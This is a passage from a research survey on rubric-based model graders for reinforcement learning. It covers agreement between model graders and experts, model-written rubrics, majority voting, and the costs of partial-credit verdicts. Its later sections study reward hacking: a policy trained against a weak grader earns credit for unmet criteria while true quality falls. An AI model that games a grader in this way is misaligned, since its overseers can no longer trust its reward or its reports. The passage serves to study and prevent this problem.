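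Reasoning could replace the official answer only on some questions. On one mathematics question and one civics question, where a grader could work out the answer, the spread stayed at 108% and 102% of its original value. On questions whose answers the grader could only check against the key, the spread fell to 30–36%. Five questions are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is plausible, because thinking for longer helps a grader derive a dose from a formula but can't supply a formula it never learned.

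### How far the examination result carries

School examinations are a favourable case because the examiners have already settled what the right answer is. A treatment plan or a legal memo often has no official answer, and the closest task to these in Lin's test was the essay. Whatever guidance the graders had, including a scale with 26 levels, they scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, and Lin had no human marks to show which.

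The lack of human marks weakens the other results too. The twelve configurations, from two model families, may agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake, and the blank and perfect sheets test only the easiest cases. The answers were also good, with the best model averaging 0.934, so the test included few of the comparisons between bad, middling and excellent answers that occur in training. The cheap graders were not weak by ordinary standards, since they were recent models that reasoned at every setting. Lin does not establish how much weaker a grader could be before it failed to apply a rubric.

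More effort did make the graders more repeatable. When Luna graded the same answer again, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. Lin gives this little weight because the scores vary around the same average. In GRPO, however, the noise affects which answer in a group scores highest. If the errors were normally distributed, low-effort Luna would correctly rank two answers that differ by 0.05 about 67% of the time, and high-effort Luna about 82%. Like other random errors, these mainly slow training.

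The largest difference from training is that nobody had optimised these answers against the graders. Lin found no reward for length itself, since Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same. But a policy in training might learn to produce some other feature that raises its score.

A grader may also disregard the reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models which had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers accurately once they had the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested a harder case by swapping in reference answers that contradicted what the graders had learned in training. The graders often went by their training instead. The swapped answers were artificial and sometimes absurd, so the test probably overstates the problem. Still, experts are most useful where the grader lacks their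 knowledge, and that is also where a reference answer is most likely to conflict with the grader's training.

### Do rubrics help weak graders most?

Gunjal and colleagues studied the same issue by training copies of one 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with four different graders. Each grader gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric to guide it. The table shows how the trained policies scored.

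| Grader | With rubric | Without rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |

The smallest grader gained the most from a rubric, and with one it trained a slightly better policy than the 32-billion-parameter grader did. But the gains don't shrink steadily as graders get larger. The 14-billion-parameter grader gained almost nothing, so the claim that rubrics help small graders most depends heavily on one row of the table.

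A second experiment supports the claim better. The researchers took about 3,000 health questions with clinician-approved answers and had a model make each answer worse, for instance by removing a warning or adding a subtle error. Graders of several sizes then scored both versions. Rubrics made every grader more likely to prefer the approved answer, and the smaller graders improved the most, as one would expect if a rubric supplies knowledge that larger graders already have.

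### Rubrics written by models

A rubric can supply expertise only if its author has it. Experts are expensive, and Chen and colleagues note that models now write most rubrics. In their survey, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved graders' accuracy by 27% on average.

The figure is in percentage points and comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Each of the benchmark's 1,147 items has an instruction and two answers, and the grader must pick the answer people preferred. The researchers tested seven graders with no rubric, with a rubric the grader wrote from the instruction, and with a rubric written by people.

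| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The average gap between the last two columns is about 26 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest grader, did better with a human rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own. But it stayed about ten points behind the others when all had human rubrics, so unlike in Lin's examinations, a good rubric didn't make the graders interchangeable.

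The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, because the benchmark's designers kept pairs that were likely to mislead a grader, such as those in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. That is why some graders without a rubric scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

It also measures how well annotators notice what a request implies, more than it measures their professional knowledge. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, but only a small part of what they added was technical. One user asked for code to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries and penalised the honest answer as incomplete. Another user asked what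 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded doing the arithmetic with an invented one.

Rubrics that models wrote using five different methods contained only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had chosen, and more than half of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Extra computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, but only 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

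A bad rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. *RubricArmor* (2026) also reports near-random results on reasoning tasks when a model wrote the rubrics directly from the question, and attributes those results to missing or vague criteria.

Better methods have since closed most of the gap on RubricBench. With the same grader, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 82.8% accuracy using model-written rubrics and 83.1% using the human ones, although the human rubrics remained better on safety. The remaining weakness seems to be in unusual cases. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for software agents only 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-written ones on a five-point scale, but the generated rubrics sometimes omitted specialised problems such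 as limits on how often an agent may call a service.

### Why model-written rubrics can still train a model well

Training results look quite different from RubricBench's. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench questions with several kinds of reward, and the policies scored as follows.

| What the grader used | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
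| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the question and a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best model-written rubric did as well as the physicians' rubric, but the model that wrote it had a reference answer, so much of the expertise still came from outside the model. Turning that answer into criteria added about four points, whereas Lin's graders needed only the official answer. One possible reason is that a medical answer has many parts, and a list of them helps a small grader more than a finished text does. It may also matter that HealthBench itself scores answers against rubrics.

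The policy's strength probably explains more of the difference. A weak policy leaves out so many obvious things that almost any sensible rubric will improve it. Skalnes and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Terra, on 105 HealthBench questions. They had three other models write rubrics and asked GPT-5.6-Terra to edit its answers, changing as little as possible, until they met every criterion of a generated rubric. Then they checked the edited answers against the physicians' rubric and calculated

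transfer = net number of physicians' criteria newly met ÷ number of physicians' criteria unmet before the edit

When the model edited its answers to meet a generated rubric, only the rubrics from Claude Opus 5 produced a gain clearly above zero on the physicians' rubric, and it was just 11%. Of the generated criteria that an answer initially failed, 82% to 87% had no effect on the physicians' rubric when the model edited the answer to meet them. When the model instead edited its answers to fail a generated rubric, they stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. The generated rubrics therefore covered what the answers already did well and mostly missed what physicians thought was lacking.

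This result comes from editing rather than training, and the physicians' rubric is an imperfect measure of quality. In the same study, it scored physicians' own answers above deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time. Still, the result fits the finding in *Chasing the Tail* that rubrics written from the prompt alone lose the ability to distinguish between strong answers, so the rubric's author needs to know more as the policy improves.

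### Giving the grader a source document

A designer can give the grader a document that contains the answer instead of asking an expert to write it down. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A model with 120 billion parameters wrote questions about each document and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria for each question. During training, the policy received only the question, while the grader, a model with 20 billion parameters, also received the rubric and the source passage.

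The passage turns many correctness criteria into equivalence criteria. A grader that can't determine whether an alloy resists corrosion can still check whether the answer agrees with the passage. The passage helps less if the answer makes a true claim that the passage omits, or if the passage is out of date.

The 8-billion-parameter policy's average reward on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The same grader supplied the reward and the final scores, so reward hacking could explain part of the gain, and the researchers had no human grades to rule that out. The policy also improved on tests that didn't use the grader. Its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. But GPQA questions have four options, so the original policy did no better than chance, and all the results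 come from one training run. Bhattarai and colleagues advise against the method if the criteria are hard to specify without experts. Someone still has to decide which of the facts in a document a good answer needs.

### The size and wording of criteria

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give practical advice on writing criteria for training. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, and their rubrics cover tasks such as business writing and scheduling.

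Mehta and colleagues recommend that each criterion test the smallest unit that still means something, because criteria that are too small reward answers that are confidently wrong. A rubric author who followed the common advice to test one thing per criterion might split the bicarbonate criterion into "names sodium bicarbonate", "gives a dose of 150 mEq" and "gives a period of four hours". An answer that recommended 1,500 mEq over four hours, a potentially fatal dose, would then earn two thirds of the credit.

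Splitting does have a statistical benefit. If the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the error in the total reward is the variance for one criterion divided by

effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The bicarbonate rubric has seven criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1, ignoring the minus sign. The square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is 23² ÷ 89, or about 5.9. The true benefit is smaller, because two of the criteria check the same calculation and a grader that misreads it will probably get both wrong.

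Mehta and colleagues also tell rubric writers to put the answer to any factual question into the criterion itself, so that the grader checks the fact instead of recalling it. Writers should first restate what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric that took the request at face value would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary.

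Finally, the author tests each criterion on the grader. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's does too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that alliteration meant repeating the initial consonant sounds of stressed syllables. This test would also expose the ambiguity in the acetaminophen criterion, because the author could change the dose to a dangerous one and see whether the verdict changed.

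After training on about 900 prompts with such rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter policy met 73.4% of criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9% and about the same as an untrained model 60 times its size. Its scores on two benchmarks by other authors also rose, by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Mehta and colleagues ran the training only once and didn't compare their rubrics with ones that ignored the recommendations, so the gains show that training with expert rubrics can work well, but not which recommendations matter.

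### Paying for expertise once or at every grade

An expert writes a rubric once for each prompt, but the grader must apply it to every answer. In the training run of Bhattarai and colleagues, each step had 64 prompts with 32 answers each, which meant 2,048 gradings. If the expert can foresee what good answers will contain, writing that down takes far less effort than using a grader that can work it out 2,048 times per step.

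Criteria are hardest to write in advance when quality depends on how the parts of an answer fit together. In one study of legal tasks that Chen and colleagues cite, ranking answers by their rubric scores gave a correlation of only 0.150 with their true order of quality, while comparing the answers in pairs gave 0.908. A list of required points seems to have missed most of what made one answer better than another.

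A rubric can leave some of the judgement to the grader. The bicarbonate criterion could accept "about 150 mEq, or another dose that the answer justifies from the patient's values". An answer that recommended 390 mEq for good reasons would then pass. But the grader would again need to know which reasons are good, and a policy in training could learn to write convincing reasons for a bad dose.

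## How closely do model graders agree with human experts?

To measure agreement, researchers have experts and the model grader mark the same answers against the same criteria, then calculate kappa, macro-F1 or another measure. The result means little by itself, because some criteria are so vague that even experts apply them differently. So researchers usually have a second expert mark the answers too, and compare the grader's agreement with experts to the agreement between the two experts.

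### The main studies

In HealthBench (May 2025), physicians graded answers to health questions, and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examines the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated the comparison on 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

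GPT-4.1 is now an old model. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a panel of five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, vote on 799 HealthBench criteria. The panel's macro-F1 against the majority of physicians ranged from 0.619 to 0.689, depending on how the prompt presented the criterion. HealthBench's own grading prompt gave the lowest score. The samples differ, and the graders ran with little or no reasoning, so this doesn't show that newer models are worse. But these results don't suggest that a year and a half of progress has brought graders closer to physicians.

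*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance. Two experts and three candidate graders marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. If these tasks had the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria each, that comes to roughly 3,500 criteria. Measured by kappa, the two best graders agreed with the experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. Measured by macro-F1, the experts agreed with each other slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.802.

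A newer finance study, *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer lead for the graders. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro with three financial analysts who each had about ten years of experience. On average, a grader and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of items, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%. However, models had written the criteria, which may have made them easier for models to apply.

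Two studies tested model graders on long research reports. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine annotators marked 303 reports. They had strong backgrounds in science and technology but were not specialists in each topic. The models' macro-F1 was at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement on criteria that cover only whether a report states a particular fact.

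The remaining study, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), tested four graders on ProfBench, the benchmark with rubrics from professionals: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People without the relevant expertise also marked 367 of the criteria, and their kappa with the experts was only 0.281. GPT-5 mini reached 0.455 on the same criteria, so it did better than laypeople while still falling well short of an expert.

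| Study | Domain | Verdicts compared | Grader with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Medicine | 3,000 | F1 0.707 | F1 0.681 |
| Han and Kim | Medicine | 799 | F1 0.619–0.689 | – |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law, finance | about 3,500 | kappa 0.535–0.605 | kappa 0.589 |
| Luan and colleagues | Finance | 4,052 | kappa 0.694 | kappa 0.622 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Professional tasks | over 3,400 | kappa 0.556–0.581 | – |
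| Sharma and colleagues | Research reports | 303 reports | F1 0.717–0.760 | at least 12 points higher |
| Huang and colleagues | Research reports | 3,695 | F1 0.840–0.893 | kappa 0.841 |

The 2025 results for law, finance and research reports come from graders that newer models have replaced. But agreement varies more between studies than between graders within a study. Among capable models, the criteria and the experts seem to matter more than the choice of grader.

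### Why experts agree in one study and not in another

PRBench's experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, while ProfBench's annotators reached 0.912. Both benchmarks consist of professional questions, so that type of question can't fully explain the disagreement.

Wording probably explains much of the difference. To meet the ProfBench criterion about the liquidity policy, an answer has to state one specific thing. PRBench also has criteria for practical utility, handling uncertainty and supplemental insight, and two competent lawyers can easily disagree about whether an answer meets those. Huang and colleagues used more explicit criteria. Each one begins "The report explicitly states or clearly paraphrases that", and their annotators reached 0.841 even with three possible verdicts.

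Rubric review also has to check whether people apply each criterion the same way. Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert check the finished rubrics, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. But two lawyers can agree that an answer should "address the main risks" and still disagree about whether a given answer does. To find such disagreements, two people have to apply the criterion to the same answer and reword it if they differ.

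Peng, Qi and colleagues (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026) came closer to that procedure. They removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or compound, tested several teams of annotators, and clarified the guidelines after a pilot. Two groups then marked the benchmark independently and reached a kappa of 0.808, even though some of the material was far longer than a legal memo. These comparisons can't prove that wording and review cause the difference in agreement, because the studies also differ in their subjects, their annotators and their share of "met" verdicts, which affects kappa.

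Physicians' disagreements are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. But missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variance, and differences between individual physicians 2.4%, so most of the disagreement is unexplained. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 criteria in Chinese, describes one type of difficult case, in which a broadly plausible answer leaves something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug.

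Rewording criteria can also do harm. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with qualifiers and examples, the graders' macro-F1 fell by 19 to 22 points, although adding short examples had raised it by 1 to 3 points. Han and Kim had a model rewrite criteria but told it not to add requirements, and found no detectable change in agreement with people. The drop in Sharma and colleagues' study probably came from added requirements that the experts had never applied.

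### What "as good as an expert" means

A claim that a grader matches human experts usually means that it agrees with one expert as often as a second expert does. Where experts often disagree with each other, a grader can meet this standard and still make mistakes that no expert would make.

A model grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that none of them would make. Suppose an answer set has 100 criteria. On 60 of them the right verdict is clear, and every expert gives it. On the other 40, each expert independently has a 75% chance of giving the more popular verdict. Two experts then agree on all 60 clear criteria and, on average, on 62.5% of the contested ones (0.75² + 0.25²), or 85 criteria in total. A grader that always gives the popular verdict on the contested criteria agrees with any one expert on an average of 30 of those 40, so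 it also reaches 85 if it gets 55 of the clear criteria right and 5 wrong.

A better test uses only the criteria on which the experts are unanimous. The counts in *FinResearchBench II* allow a rough version of this test. All three analysts agreed on 3,112 of the 4,052 items. The three graders unanimously contradicted them on 38 of these and disagreed among themselves on another 245, so one or two graders were wrong on each of those. On average, then, a grader was wrong on between 4% and 6.5% of the items that the analysts found clear. That is a good result, but not as good as "more consistent with the analysts than they are with each other" would suggest.

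On ProfBench, by contrast, vague criteria can't explain why the graders agree with the experts at only about 0.58, if the annotators really do agree with each other at 0.912. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched in 97.2% of cases across eight runs, so its disagreements with the experts are mostly stable and look more like errors of judgement than noise.

Graders can agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts, so their agreement can't replace expert ratings. Han and Kim found the parts of a rubric on which their five graders disagreed most and had a model clarify them. On news summaries that experts had rated, this raised Krippendorff's alpha among the graders by 0.069, but the correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

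### Grading long agent work

Many criteria now apply to the work of agents, which can run to tens of thousands of words. Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 judgements on such criteria. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400 tokens. A coding criterion may require the grader to check every tool call in the transcript.

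They scored 18 graders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. In the notation used earlier for grading errors, this is (t + 1 − f)/2, so the score also gives the quantity that sets the speed of learning when errors are random:

t − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

| Grader | Reports | t − f | Coding | t − f |
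|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 0.89 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 0.78 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.76 | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 0.03 | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 0.89 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

The best graders nearly match the human annotators. This comparison may slightly understate the graders' quality, because the reference verdicts came from resolving disagreements among the annotators, which favours the annotators. On reports, a small grader such as Qwen3.5-9B does only slightly worse. On coding transcripts, its t − f falls to 0.43, so training with it would take more than twice as long as with a perfect grader, even if all its errors were random.

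Some of the graders' errors follow patterns. Peng and colleagues read the errors of the strongest graders and found two main kinds. Some graders accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and some add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. In one case, a rule required the agent to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English. The three best graders mostly made different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient.

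A strict prompt, which told the grader to pass only explicit and complete fulfilment, raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The first two were the weakest of the six graders in this test, and Kimi K2.6 was the strongest. Peng and colleagues conclude that weak graders are more sensitive to prompts, but Kimi K2.6's score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. The test also used only about 170 coding items, of which perhaps 30 were unmet, so a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points. The safer conclusion is that a prompt that helps one grader may harm another.

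Grading several criteria in one call saves money because the grader reads the answer only once. On reports, this changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. The losses were severe on coding transcripts, where GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call, 19.3 with three and 35.4 with five, which put it below random guessing. Luan and colleagues put a report's entire list of criteria, about 139 on average, into a single prompt and got the same verdict in three runs 91% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a grader can repeat a wrong verdict just as reliably as a right one.

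### What majority voting can correct

A grader that gives different verdicts on different runs can vote: it judges the same criterion several times, and the most common verdict counts. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that the majority of k runs is right, for odd k, is

P(k) = sum over j from (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. With p = 0.8, three votes raise the chance of a correct verdict to 0.90 and five votes to 0.94. With p = 0.4, they lower it to 0.35 and 0.32. Voting makes a grader more certain of whatever it already tends to say.

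Peng and colleagues found that voting added at most 1.2 points on reports and 4.5 on coding, with most of the gain coming within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, it was wrong more often than right and a single run was correct only 10.5% of the time, so more votes could only reinforce its errors there.

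Voting among repeated grades from one model has limited value for training, because it reduces random errors but leaves the systematic ones that a policy can exploit. A panel of different models should do better because the best graders share few of their mistakes, although it can't correct an error that most of its members make.

### Why two verdicts agree better than three

Some rubrics allow a third verdict, "partially met", which earns half the credit. Graders agree with people much less often when this verdict is available. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, and with two newer graders.

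| Grader | Macro-F1 with three verdicts | Macro-F1 with two verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 | 0.235 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.087 |

Both studies obtained the two-verdict scores by counting "partially met" as "not met". The graders didn't judge the answers again, so the improvement comes entirely from merging those two verdicts. With three verdicts, a grader has to agree with the expert on two boundaries, and the one between a partial answer and an inadequate one is often subjective.

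Macro-F1 magnifies the problem because it gives the middle verdict a third of the weight, however rare that verdict is. Suppose an expert marks 50 criteria as met, 10 as partially met and 40 as not met. The grader marks 45 of the 50 met criteria as met and 5 as partially met. It marks 3 of the 10 partially met criteria as met, 3 as partially met and 4 as not met. It marks 36 of the 40 unmet criteria as not met and 4 as partially met. The two agree on 84% of the criteria, but macro-F1 is only 0.70 because the F1 for "partially met" is 0.27. Merging the lower two verdicts raises agreement to 92% and macro-F1 to 0.92.

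In training, using only two verdicts, met or not met, makes the reward more reliable but rules out partial credit. More answers in a group may then receive the same score, so the policy learns less from comparing them. A rubric writer can often get both reliability and partial credit by replacing one broad criterion with two narrower ones, each of which is either met or not.

### Answers that nobody has optimised

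All these studies use answers from models that had not trained against the grader being tested, so the answers contain only the mistakes those models happen to make. But training against a grader favours the answers it scores highest, including those it scores too highly.

Even a small error rate matters under this kind of selection. Suppose none of the 16 answers in a group meets a certain criterion, and the grader wrongly passes 5% of such answers. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer gets undeserved credit is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the answers are otherwise equal, any answer wrongly given credit receives the highest advantage in the group.

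An agreement study reports the same 5% error rate whether the grader's errors are random or caused by a confident tone or a familiar phrase. If they are random, the rate will still be 5% at the start of the next batch, but if tone or phrasing causes them, it will rise as training continues.

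## What happens when a model is trained against a weak grader?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a grader's errors grow during training, in medicine and in science, by having better graders score the same model answers as the training grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in each subject with the same prompts, rubrics and settings, once against a weak grader and once against a strong one. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics but never supplied reward, so any difference between its scores and the training grader's comes from how the graders applied the rubrics.

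### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers chose the two training graders by having several candidates mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject and comparing the verdicts with the panel's majority vote. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
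|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

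The three figures for each subject add up to 100, so the false positives are shares of all verdicts. As shares of the criteria that the answers failed to meet, they are larger. If the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria, as the panel's scores suggest, GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B passed 7% and 8%. GPT-4o-mini became the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one.

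The weak and strong training graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, differed much less in how well they matched human experts. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine, macro-F1 was 0.763 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B. In science it was 0.745 and 0.801. The panel's members scored between 0.794 and 0.813, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. The panel is therefore a convincing check on GPT-4o-mini, but when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may well be wrong.

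### What the policy learned from each

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy newly learned was real. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but marked it as not met 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the policy gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the last two, the rate is 50%.

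With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member judged the answers to have met.

The level of the rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Random errors alone would keep it above zero, because some criteria would pass by chance at one check and not at the previous one. The rate could also rise without exploitation if the policy ran out of real improvements and only chance credits remained, but then the training reward would level off too. In both weak-grader runs, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks how many of the training grader's "met"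 verdicts a stronger grader rejects, similarly argues that a fixed bias in either grader can't widen the gap between their scores.

HealthBench gives a check that depends on neither the training rubrics nor the panel. GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on 1,000 of its questions.

| Training grader | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
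| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

By step 200, the policy trained against the weak grader had made about three quarters of the largest gain produced by the strong grader. It then lost about a fifth of that gain, while its training reward showed no sign of a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### How the graders went wrong

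Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing what the grader had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three kinds. Invented answers, judged against one of the real criteria, can illustrate all three. The criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

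In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might compare plasma with red cells correctly but never mention dilution. In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. An answer might say that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and the grader would assume that the explanation was implied. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a different claim on the right topic, such as an answer that said only that blood volume increases.

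The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The grader did this despite a clear instruction in its prompt to pass such a criterion only if the answer met every part.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric grading. Some of the similarity may come from their method, because the same model described every case under instructions to leave out the subject matter. But Peng and colleagues, who used different graders and much longer material, also found that strong graders accept partial evidence.

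### A stopping signal from the policy itself

If the policy peaks at step 200, stopping there may be the best remedy for a weak grader. Finding the peak with the panel requires running three frontier models at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities. They call this signal the self-internalization gap.

They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each test question. For every answer, they compute the average log-probability per token twice, with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

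gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.5 means that a typical token is about 61% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes what it would write if it could see the rubric.

This works because the policy answers well when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The policy trained against the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Its score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the gap compares its score without the rubric to a fairly stable target.

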